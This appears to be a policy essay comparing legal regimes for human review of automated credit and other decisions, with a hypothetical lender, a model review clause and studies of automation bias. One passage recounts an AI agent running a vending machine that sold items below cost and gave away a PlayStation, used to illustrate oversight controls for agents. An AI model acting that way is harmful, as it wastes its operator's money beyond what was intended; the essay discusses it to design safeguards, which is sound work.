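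The wait could be much longer for systems already in use. According to Orrick, a system that reaches the market before the new date has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. A lender that buys a system in November 2027 and does not substantially modify it could stay outside these rules for years. This gives companies a reason to buy early and to avoid improvements that might count as substantial.

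### Review on request

Under Colorado's law, human review starts when the applicant requests it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of SB 26-189, describes the steps. The developer gives the deployer documentation that includes instructions for human review. The deployer tells people that it uses the system and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explains the system's role in plain language. The person can then have factual errors corrected and request meaningful human review and reconsideration.

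Being federally regulated does not exempt the lender from these duties. The 2024 law had conditional exemptions for some federally regulated entities, but Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law dropped them. The lender also cannot refuse to correct an applicant's data on the ground that federal financial privacy law covers it. Colorado's privacy act has an exception for such data, but the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that the exception does not apply to the new right of correction.

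A right to review does little for someone who cannot tell that anything went wrong. Under the rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed in August, a notice could not just cite "internal standards", but citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be enough. A company that could not accurately explain the main reasons for the system's influence would be in breach, which is a serious problem for a lender with an opaque system. However, a lender that already sent the refusal notice required by federal credit law would only have to add information about the system, the applicant's rights and how to use them.

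Under the draft, if the lender refused someone because a document was missing, it would have to say which document, but it would not have to accept the document until the applicant asked for human review. An applicant with a missing payslip would therefore have to start a formal review just to hand it in.

Suppose 4% of the refused applicants ask for a review. The lender then reviews 1,200 files a year, which takes 400 hours, or a fifth of one employee's time. If wrongly refused applicants ask at the same rate as everyone else, a person sees 60 of the 1,500 wrong refusals. Even if they are five times as likely to ask, nobody reviews 1,200 of the wrong refusals. The people who ask may also be those with the most time, education or confidence rather than the strongest cases.

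Review on request is cheap, and it directs reviewers to people who care about the result and can supply new facts. It works better for letting people contest decisions than for catching errors. A lender that wants to catch errors would also need another check, such as reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody contests.

The right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the lender earns $40 on a small loan and a review costs $15, it might argue that reviews are unreasonable for its smallest loans, whose applicants may be the poorest. That argument would be weak if the lender counted the total cost of reviews, because one-fifth of a salary is little for a business with 100,000 applications. The argument would be stronger if a campaign group persuaded all 30,000 refused applicants to ask for a review.

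California's privacy rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, let a business choose whether to protect people before or after an automated decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the business must either let people opt out of the decision and use an alternative process, or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. An opt-out can prevent harm, but people have to choose it before they know whether the automated decision would harm them.

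### Colorado's timetable and the federal threat

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The attorney general did not adopt the rules until six weeks before the law takes effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups complained about the short time to comply and possible conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or else staged dates.

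The attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise neither binds future enforcement nor defines those violations. The complaint is reasonable, because a lender cannot hire and train reviewers in December for a rule it first saw in late November. But the statute had named human review in May, so a company that had made no preparations by December can't blame the rules for all of the delay.

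The lawsuit by xAI, now part of SpaceX, could matter more than the timetable. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, before the legislature replaced it. But the court's order against enforcement, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, also covers any replacement passed in the same session.

The order does more than pause enforcement, because it bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Even if the court ruled against xAI in March 2027, the lender could escape enforcement over a review it refused in January. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so nobody could enforce applicants' right to a review if a lender violated it during that period.

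The federal government has also opposed state AI laws, but the executive order of December 2025 could not repeal them, which would take an Act of Congress or a successful court case. A federal bill to override them was stuck in committee in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026). The date in that title belonged to the 2024 law. Mills found no federal AI law in force in October.

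### Decisions reserved to a professional

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether treatment is necessary, and they must consider the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer carries the legal duty, but the professional could also lose their licence.

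The human acts before the denial takes effect, as under the GDPR's ban, but the statute specifies who that human must be. A doctor can recognise that a standard treatment would be dangerous for a particular patient. Doctors also answer to a professional body the insurer does not control, which may help them resist pressure to agree with the system.

Other states have passed similar laws. A 2025 Texas law bars the companies that review medical claims for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent judgment. The Texas wording seems stricter than California's, though that depends on when a recommendation counts as part of the determination. If a system drafts a denial and a doctor signs it, a strict reading would treat the determination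 as partly made by the system.

These laws restrict denials but leave an insurer fairly free to approve care automatically. That is sensible where a wrong denial hurts the patient and a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. It is less clearly right for lending, because a borrower who gets a loan she cannot repay may be worse off than one the lender refuses.

Reserved decisions are expensive, and there may not be enough professionals to make them. The approach also requires a profession with recognised skills and duties of its own. Doctors belong to one, but no comparable profession decides on personal loans. A legislature could create a licence for credit officers, but unless the licensing body could discipline them, the licence would show little more than that they had been trained.

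### The official who signs

An official who decides on an AI system's advice may fall outside Article 22C, but Huq argues that an older rule of English public law still applies. The rule comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, a 1970s case about schools. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to go ahead with the plan.

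The order was unlawful. Lord Diplock held that the minister had to ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the council was acting unreasonably, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

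Huq applies this to AI-assisted decisions. An official who relies substantially on a recommendation should ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, and whether the facts of the case are right. How thoroughly the official must check depends on the statute and on how heavily the decision relies on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils in *AI in local decision making* that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of the main inputs.

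Unlike with the GDPR's ban and Article 22C, an authority cannot escape this duty by adding a human, because the duty applies when a human has signed the decision. But the duty is weak. Huq explains that the authority chooses what to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because information about a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once the authority relies heavily on the system.

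Huq's solution requires less of the courts, but they may defer to officials who made a few superficial inquiries. An official who reads the developer's brochure has made some inquiry, and a judge would have to decide whether any reasonable authority could have stopped there. A person must also have the time and money to bring a case.

The duty binds public authorities, so it would not apply to a private lender. If a public body ran the same loan scheme, an official who signed the 120 refusals a day without knowing the system's error rate would be in a similar position to the minister. The authority could test the system once, repeat the test at intervals and give its officials the results. Nobody would expect a new inquiry for each file.

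### Why AI agents strain every approach

All of these rules depend on somebody being able to identify a decision and assign a human to it, which is hard when an AI agent works in many small steps. Suppose the lender's agent takes 20 steps for each application, or 8,000 steps a day. Approving each step in ten seconds would take over 22 hours, so the lender would need almost three people working full-time on approvals.

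The GDPR's ban becomes hard to apply because it is unclear which step is the decision. A loan officer may sign the refusal after an AI agent has chosen which documents to request, which income to count and how to describe the applicant. A court following the reasoning in SCHUFA might treat one of those earlier steps as the decision. The court would need a detailed record of what the agent did, and so would an applicant contesting the result in Britain.

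The AI Act's duty depends on people being able to follow the system's behaviour and stop it in time. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents may work too fast for this, especially when several interact. A stop button is most useful if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, but agents often act in situations that nobody specified. Undoing their work requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist. Stopping the lender's agent after it has promised a customer a loan but before it has paid out is not obviously safer than letting it finish.

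The developer may also lack the information it needs to design oversight. Many agents run on a model from another company, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not require model makers to disclose enough detail. If the lender assesses applicants with a general-purpose assistant that was never intended for credit decisions, Article 25 makes the lender the developer in law, with the developer's duties for a system whose inner workings it has probably never seen.

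Colorado's right to review works better in one respect. It applies to the outcome, so the applicant does not have to know which step went wrong. But the review comes late, and some applicants never receive a formal refusal. If an agent asks for the same bank statement three times, an applicant may give up, and the lender might record her as having withdrawn. SB 1120 does forbid the software to delay care as well as deny it, but a doctor who sees only the finished file may not notice that the agent caused a delay.

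Since a person cannot approve every step, a company has to decide where to put the controls. It can require approval for certain types of action, limit how much the agent may spend, or let it act alone only when someone can undo the step.

Approval by action type would let the lender's agent read documents and calculate affordability by itself, but a person would have to approve each refusal before the agent sends it. That would reduce the number of approvals from 8,000 a day to 120. However, the person may not notice an error that the agent made 15 steps earlier. Whoever lists the actions that need approval also has to anticipate which ones could cause harm, and few people would think to include "request another document".

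Spending limits are easy for a board to set and for software to enforce. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine in 2025. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, and the system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it in its offices. A limit on total losses would have caught the losses on the cubes, but a limit on each transaction would have missed them because each was small. Preventing the PlayStation giveaway would have taken a rule requiring approval for gifts rather than a spending limit.

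A spending limit would protect the lender from an agent that approved too many loans, but it would not prevent the 1,500 wrong refusals, because a wrong refusal costs the lender nothing at the time. The lender could instead limit the number of refusals, for example by pausing the agent if it recommended more than 150 in a day. That would catch a sudden fault but not a steady 5% error rate.

Reversible steps give a reviewer time to correct a decision. The lender could hold each refusal as a draft for 48 hours, so that a reviewer could withdraw it before it affected the applicant. This only helps if someone reviews the refusals in that time. The lender must also ask who can reverse the step. It can easily reopen a file a month later, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat she wanted to rent.

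For loan refusals, requiring approval before the letter goes out probably protects applicants best, with a delay to give the reviewer time and a numerical limit to catch sudden faults. For an agent that spends money, the spending limit should come first. Gardhouse and colleagues add that oversight can remove much of an agent's commercial value, which lies in working without people. A company therefore has a reason to choose the lightest control the law accepts, and a general duty such as Article 14(3) gives it wide discretion to do so.

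### The lender under each approach

The table assumes that the lender starts with no reviewers, that none of the GDPR's exceptions applies, that the AI Act's duties are in force for its system, and that 4% of refused applicants ask for a review where they can. The range for wrong refusals covers two assumptions: that wrongly refused applicants ask at the same rate as other refused applicants, or that they ask five times as often. The final row is for a hypothetical lending law like SB 1120. A person who reviews a wrong refusal may not correct it.

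| Approach | Who bears the duty | When the human acts | Refusals a person reads each year | Wrong refusals among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on purely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | The lender, and perhaps a credit agency | Before the refusal takes effect | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Permission with safeguards (UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D) | The lender | After the refusal, if the applicant objects | About 1,200 | 60 to 300 |
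| Duty to build and staff for oversight (EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | The developer for the design, the lender for the staff | While the system is in use | No fixed number; depends on the design and instructions | Unknown |
| Review on request (Colorado, SB 26-189) | The lender, with documentation from the developer | After the refusal, if the applicant asks and review is commercially reasonable | Up to about 1,200 | Up to 60 to 300 |
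| Decision reserved to a professional (modelled on California's SB 1120) | The lender, with a licensed credit officer making the decision | Before the refusal takes effect | 30,000 | 1,500 |

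## Defining a review that is more than a signature

To prevent rubber-stamping, a law must define review so that a signature alone does not qualify. The Colorado General Assembly's definition of "meaningful human review" is a useful starting point because a regulator can check each part separately. The deployer must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors.

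This wording matters a lot in Colorado. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that the legislature dropped the earlier law's mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. Because the Act no longer requires lenders to assess their systems as a whole, reviews of individual refusals may be the main occasion when anyone compares the outputs with the facts.

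### Colorado's five elements

A reviewer without authority can only pass a complaint to someone else. The definition excludes such reviewers, but a lender can grant authority in a job description and take it away in practice. For example, confirming a refusal might take one click, while reversing it takes a written case and the approval of two managers. An investigator could expose this by timing both procedures and counting the reversals that managers later undid. The investigator could also compare the bonuses of reviewers who often disagree with the system and those who rarely do.

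The primary evidence element addresses misleading summaries. The lender's system might report "irregular income" for a nurse who works through two agencies, when her payslips show steady earnings. The lender could comply on paper by attaching the payslips to the file and adding a box for the reviewer to tick. A log of opened documents would show if the reviewer ticked the box without opening the payslips. If the reviewer opened them but didn't consider them, the written reasons might show it by never mentioning a fact from outside the system's summary. The word "available" leaves another loophole, because a lender that deletes bank statements once the system has extracted the totals has little primary evidence left to consider. A regulator would find this in the lender's retention policy, because no single file would show it.

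Training is meant to stop the lender from assigning reviews to whoever is free. A half-hour video with a certificate at the end would technically count as training, but the certificate proves only attendance. The reviewer's score on a set of old files, including some the system got wrong, is better evidence. The training materials are also worth checking, because materials with no example of a wrong output probably teach reviewers to expect none.

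The hardest element to prove is whether a reviewer defaults to the output, because it concerns how someone reached an answer. A policy that tells reviewers to use independent judgment is weak evidence, since any company can adopt one. The best direct evidence is a judgment the reviewer recorded before seeing the output. But the lender's reviewers receive only recommended refusals, so they know the recommendation as soon as a file arrives. To hide it, the lender would have to mix in files that the system recommends approving. Mixing 1,000 of these with 1,000 refusals would add about 333 hours of review a year, at 20 minutes per file, and would also catch some wrong approvals.

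Information about the output protects against misuse, such as applying a score built for credit cards to a car loan. However, the reviewer need only have "access" to this information, so a 60-page manual in a shared folder would be enough. A regulator could ask reviewers to name a kind of applicant for whom the system is unreliable, and could compare the factors the system lists in different files. If all 120 refusals in a day cite "credit history and income", those factors don't explain why any particular applicant was refused.

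### What the AI Act and California leave out

Under Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Colorado's definition covers what the reviewer does, such as considering evidence, while Article 14(4) covers only abilities. An overseer could have all of these abilities and never use them, or be aware of automation bias and still not resist it.

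California's three conditions for human involvement serve mainly to settle whether the state's rules apply at all, so they are short.

| What a review needs | Colorado's statute | EU AI Act, Article 14(4) | California's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence beyond the output | Yes, if available | No | Yes |
| Training | Yes | No, but Article 26 requires it | Only an understanding of the output and its use |
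| Guard against automatic agreement | Must not default to the output | Must be able to remain aware of automation bias | Must weigh the output against other information |
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| Power to stop the whole system | No | Yes | No |
| Enough time for each case | No | No | No |
| Protection for reviewers who disagree | No | No | No |

Colorado's statutory definition of the review an applicant can request does not mention time. This is the most important omission, because a reviewer with one minute per file cannot use the other powers. Time does count when a company tries to rebut the state's presumption of influence, so a lender with hurried reviewers may find it harder to argue that the Act does not apply.

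Protection for dissent is missing for a similar reason. All three texts describe the reviewer and mostly ignore the reviewer's employer. Article 26's duty to give overseers "support" might help people like the Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides, but a drafter should not rely on it.

### Colorado's rule on human review

Colorado's attorney general tried to fill some of these gaps by rule. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) covered human review in Rule 7.7, which became Rule 8.7 in the October draft. Where feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Upper management could not steer reviewers, and the company had to protect them from retaliation. Reviewers needed training in accuracy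 and objectivity, in the information the system considers, and in the subject matter.

The August draft also required the company, where possible, to suspend the adverse outcome during the review. This helps a tenant whose landlord has declined to renew her lease, since she can stay until the review ends, but it does much less for the lender's applicants, who still have no loan.

Under the draft, the reviewer had to choose the kind of review that could change the result. In one example, a property company declines to renew a lease because its records list several violations. The records omit that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the system again would repeat the mistake, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's new evidence. In another example, the records are correct and the tenant has always paid on time, which suggests that the system malfunctioned.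 The company then has to examine the system and, if the fault cannot be fixed, make a new decision from the evidence.

A third example is less convincing. A shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer checks that the system worked properly and that her credit score was below the cut-off. The draft required no review of the underlying evidence, because the system had "functioned as expected". That is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires every meaningful review to consider primary evidence. The example would also be a poor model for the lender, because a system that always misreads agency payslips may show no technical fault, and a reviewer who checked only for faults would confirm the nurse's refusal.

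Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objected that the October version was still more prescriptive than the statute, which he said "requires only" a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statute also requires primary evidence, information about the output and a reviewer who does not default to that output. His objection is stronger against additions that have no clear basis in the statute, such as the independence of the reviewer. Even so, a lender with a single loan officer would probably be excused from the independence requirement by the words "whenever feasible".

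NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed uniform deadlines and argued that a review should evaluate the decision and its primary evidence without auditing the system's technical output. That approach would protect the customer in the store card example better than the draft did. NetChoice also warned that too much human involvement brings back the inconsistency that automated tools reduce. That can happen, and a lender can measure it by giving the same files to two reviewers. But consistency has limited value if the system makes the same mistake about every agency nurse.

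Other critics, including EPIC and its fellow consumer groups, wanted stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what reviewers actually considered. The August draft required a record of the evidence "available to the reviewer", along with timestamps, the reviewer's identity and training, and a written justification. A lender could meet the evidence requirement with a file that the reviewer never opened, and Thornhill's request would close that gap.

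Staney reports that the version adopted in November gives companies 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review, and that AI "may not assist" in it. The August draft had the same three requirements, but its wording may differ from the adopted version on other points.

The ban on AI assistance prevents a lender from using a second model to check the first and calling that a review. It may also prevent a reviewer from using software that helps catch errors by flagging mismatches between the stated income and the bank statements. Tools that only summarise or organise information are probably still allowed, because the Act excludes them from its definition of automated decision-making technology.

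### Whether the principal factors are enough

Colorado's definition entitles the reviewer to the principal factors behind an output but does not require disclosure of "proprietary source code, model weights, or other trade secrets". Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and a loan officer could do little with them. To disagree with the system about an applicant, a reviewer needs to know which facts it used, which of them counted against the applicant, and for which kinds of applicant it is unreliable.

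If the lender has written standards, the reviewer can often find a wrong refusal by comparing the payslips with those standards, without knowing how the model works. A reviewer could find all 1,500 of the lender's wrong refusals this way, because each of these applicants met its standards. The principal factors still save time, because a reviewer who sees "two missed payments" can start with the payment record.

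It is harder for a reviewer to disagree with the system if the lender's only standard is the system's own prediction, for example if the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 8%. A reviewer may discover that the prediction was based on an income figure $300 a month too low, but can't tell whether the correct figure would bring the risk below 8%. Finding out requires running the system again with the corrected income, which takes access to the system but not to its weights. The August draft required such a rerun when an applicant had corrected her data and asked for reconsideration.

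A reviewer who thinks the model gives too much weight to a recent job change is in a weaker position. Rerunning the file without the job change would show how much it affected this applicant's result. To judge whether it should have, the developer or the lender's analysts would have to study how thousands of earlier borrowers repaid. Reviewers therefore need someone to refer such doubts to, and the principal factors alone don't give them grounds to reverse the decision.

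The phrase "other trade secrets" could cause more trouble than the protection of code and weights. A developer might claim that the relative importance of each factor, or even the system's error rates, are trade secrets. Under the August draft, a developer that withheld information had to cite its legal authority. If it relied on trade secrecy, it also had to inform the deployer as required without revealing the secret. The lender can hardly judge whether such a claim is valid, but it can insist on seeing the error rates before buying a system.

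Crenshaw argued that giving applicants their scores might let someone work out a model's logic. This is less of a concern with reviewers, because the lender employs them and can bind them to confidentiality. A law can therefore let reviewers see more than applicants do.

### What records can prove

Colorado's statute requires deployers to keep, for three years after a decision, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The lender could record how long each review took, which documents the reviewer opened, the reviewer's reasons, how often reviewers changed the result (the override rate), and how they performed on planted test cases.

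Review times and logs of opened documents are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. If a reviewer confirmed a refusal after 40 seconds and the file held 30 pages of bank statements, the reviewer did not read them. A recorded time of 20 minutes shows only that the file was open that long, and the reviewer may have been away from the desk. Reviewers who know that the software counts opened documents will soon learn to click on all of them.

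Written reasons reveal more, provided they mention something specific to the applicant. An auditor can look for identical wording across files and check a sample of reasons against the documents. But a reviewer can write a sensible justification after deciding to agree, and a language model can produce one in seconds, so reasons that look thoughtful are weaker evidence than they once were.

The override rate is easy to calculate but can be misleading. Perfect reviewers would reverse all 1,500 of the lender's wrong refusals, a rate of 5%. Reviewers who reversed one refusal in 20 at random would have the same rate, but on average they would correct only 75 wrong refusals and reverse 1,425 correct ones. A rate of 1% could mean that the system had improved and made only 300 mistakes, all of which the reviewers caught, or that it still made 1,500 mistakes and the reviewers caught a fifth of them.

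The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in July that a review should be judged by whether the person has the practical ability and authority to override the output, not by whether they routinely do so. This is a good reason not to set a quota for reversals, but the rate still matters, because a lender has cause to investigate when a reviewer confirms 5,000 files without one reversal. The August draft instead treated a full reversal as a sign that the review had been meaningful, although a careless reviewer can also reverse decisions.

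Planted test cases are the most direct measure of whether reviewers notice errors. The lender takes old refusals that it knows to be wrong, changes the names and puts them among the day's files. It must remove them before any letters go out. If a reviewer catches eight of ten planted cases in a month, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Catching 96 of 120 over a year would narrow the range to roughly 72% to 87%. Planted cases contain only the kinds of error that the lender already knows about, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted files. A reviewer who reversed every refusal would score 100%, so someone else should recheck a sample of the reversals.

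Taken together, the records can distinguish between reviewers who look the same on a single measure. Suppose two reviewers each reverse the system's decision in 1% of their files. One takes about 50 seconds per file, rarely opens a bank statement and catches two of ten planted errors. The other takes 18 minutes per file, cites the documents and catches nine. The first reviewer is probably passive. If the second keeps up this performance, the most likely explanation for the low reversal rate is that the system now makes fewer mistakes.

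### Staffing the review

Reviewing 30,000 refusals a year at 20 minutes each takes 10,000 hours. After holidays, sickness and training, each reviewer has perhaps 1,700 hours a year, so the lender needs about six full-time reviewers. Five would be enough only if they spent all eight hours of all 250 working days on files. Giving each of the six reviewers ten planted cases a month would take another 240 hours a year, which would use up their spare time. Checking whether reviewers agree with the system when they can't see its recommendation would take part of a seventh reviewer's time.

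At one minute each, the same 30,000 files take 500 hours, less than a third of one person's year. Both arrangements produce a human decision on every file. If a 20-minute review costs $15, the 20-minute reviews cost $450,000 a year and the one-minute reviews $22,500. The longer reviews cost $300 per wrong refusal found if reviewers find all 1,500, or $600 if they find half.

Staney notes that employers bought AI ranking tools so that recruiters could work faster, and that complying with Colorado's rules now takes time at the same step where the tools had saved it. Similarly, the lender's system still saves the work of deciding 70,000 other applications, but careful review removes much of the saving on refusals.

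A statutory minimum of 20 minutes would suit few real files. A reviewer can confirm a recent bankruptcy in two minutes but might need an hour for a self-employed applicant with three sources of income. Reviewers who finished early would wait before pressing the button. The lender can instead time trained reviewers on a sample of each kind of file and hire accordingly. If the easier half of the refusals took 10 minutes each and the harder half took 30, the total would still be 10,000 hours.

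Some days are also busier than average. If 180 refusals arrive on a Monday, reviewing them takes 60 hours. Six reviewers have at most 48 hours between them, so the lender must either hold some letters until Tuesday or shorten the reviews. A law that sets only a deadline for the answer encourages the lender to shorten the reviews.

### A model clause

The following clause could go into a law that requires review before the decision or one that grants it on request:

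> The deployer must assign each review to a named person who took no part in the original decision and can change it without anyone else's approval. Before confirming an adverse decision, the reviewer must examine the original documents and anything the applicant has submitted, and give reasons that refer to them. The deployer must tell the reviewer which facts about the applicant most affected the output and which kinds of case the system handles unreliably. It must allow as much time as trained reviewers need for that kind of case, and must not penalise reviewers for disagreeing with the system. It must regularly test reviewers on cases for which it knows the correct decision, and keep the test results for three years.

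The clause contains no minimum number of minutes and no target override rate, because reviewers could meet the one by waiting and the other by reversing files at random. It also leaves out Colorado's ban on AI assistance, since a reviewer who must examine the documents can still benefit from software that finds a mismatch in them. The reasons for the wording are as follows:

- "A named person" gives the regulator someone to question, and lets the lender connect decisions with test results.
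- "Took no part in the original decision" matters because people tend to defend their own decisions. If no human has decided yet, the condition costs the lender nothing.
- "Without anyone else's approval" rules out the arrangement in which a refusal takes one click and a reversal takes two managers.
- "Examine the original documents" omits Colorado's word "available", so a lender that has deleted the bank statements cannot confirm a refusal that depends on them.
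- "Anything the applicant has submitted" covers facts that the system never had, such as the result of the investigation in the lease example.
- "Reasons that refer to them" excludes standard text that would fit any file.
- "Which facts about the applicant most affected the output" excludes a generic list of factors, while the developer's code and weights stay secret.
- "For which kinds of case the system is unreliable" makes the lender obtain the system's error rates or measure them itself, and tells reviewers where to spend their time.
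- "The time that trained reviewers need" obliges the lender to measure that time, and to delay letters or hire staff when the volume rises.
- "Must not penalise reviewers" covers bonuses and promotions as well as dismissal. A target for files closed per hour would probably breach it if reversals take longer than confirmations.
- "Cases whose correct result it knows" produces the one record that directly measures whether reviewers catch errors, and three years matches the period for which Colorado already requires records.

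## Checking whether human reviewers catch the errors

A lender can comply fully with such a clause and still employ reviewers who miss most of the wrong refusals. To check its reviewers, the lender has to measure how many of the system's errors they leave uncorrected and how many of its correct outputs they change to wrong ones. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls these failures undercorrection and overcorrection.

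### Doctors advised by language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can score answers as right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. Then they saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones.

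In the 48 cases where the physician started out right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 31 (65%). They resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so difficult questions may have produced both convincing citations and weak resistance. A lender should still be wary of a screen that attaches a document to every refusal, because a payslip next to the words "irregular income" can look like proof to a reviewer who doesn't read it.

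The published counts also imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians therefore did better with the model than without it, but about five points worse than the model alone. That would be a good result for a clinic deciding whether to give its doctors an AI assistant, but not for a lender that already uses an AI system and wants to know whether reviewers improve its decisions.

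Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

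The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because everyone had received it. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice on three cases rather than from following bad advice.

### Time pressure, effort and explanations

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led an expert to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their wrong answers were further from the truth. More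 experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Beck and colleagues tested how well people catch errors in a clerical task. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The workers rejected 82% of the figures that contained a slip such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31% when spotting the error meant applying a rule from the instructions. In another table, the figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21% of the workers judged it correctly.

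The lender's reviewers would probably notice if the system recorded an income of $4,300 as $3,400. They would be less likely to notice if it broke a rule about adding up earnings from two agencies.

Some workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections than the others, including fewer mistaken ones, and their accuracy was almost the same (68% against 66%). A lender that requires written reasons only for reversals should expect a similar effect, with reviewers reversing fewer refusals, whether the refusals were right or wrong. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, though it was only £0.75. Workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did.

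Explanations have a mixed record in helping reviewers catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the whole task. A reviewer can check the lender's system in seconds if its reason is "income of $2,100 on the March payslip", but has nothing to check if the reason is "insufficient affordability".

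### Bankers and recruiters

The experiment closest to the lender's situation is reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and decided how much of a hypothetical loan they would repay. Bankers earned more for choosing people who had decided to repay more, and recruiters earned more for choosing people who had solved more sums.

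About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so participants could see a minus sign next to "Female".

Participants followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. With the discriminatory model, they chose fewer Italians than participants without AI did, and male participants went from favouring women to favouring men. The fair model reduced the gender bias, but German participants who used it were as biased against Italians as those without AI.

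However, participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This cost them money, because bankers with the discriminatory model chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, about the same as bankers without AI, whereas following every recommendation would have yielded 120. The professionals thus lost most of the benefit of the model's accuracy, and their decisions still reflected some of its discrimination.

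The artificial task limits how far this applies to a bank. The professionals had no files to consult and knew little about what predicts success at adding up numbers. In 13 follow-up interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. People may also follow biased advice more closely in other settings. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants' choices of whom to interview reflected the racial bias in simulated AI suggestions.

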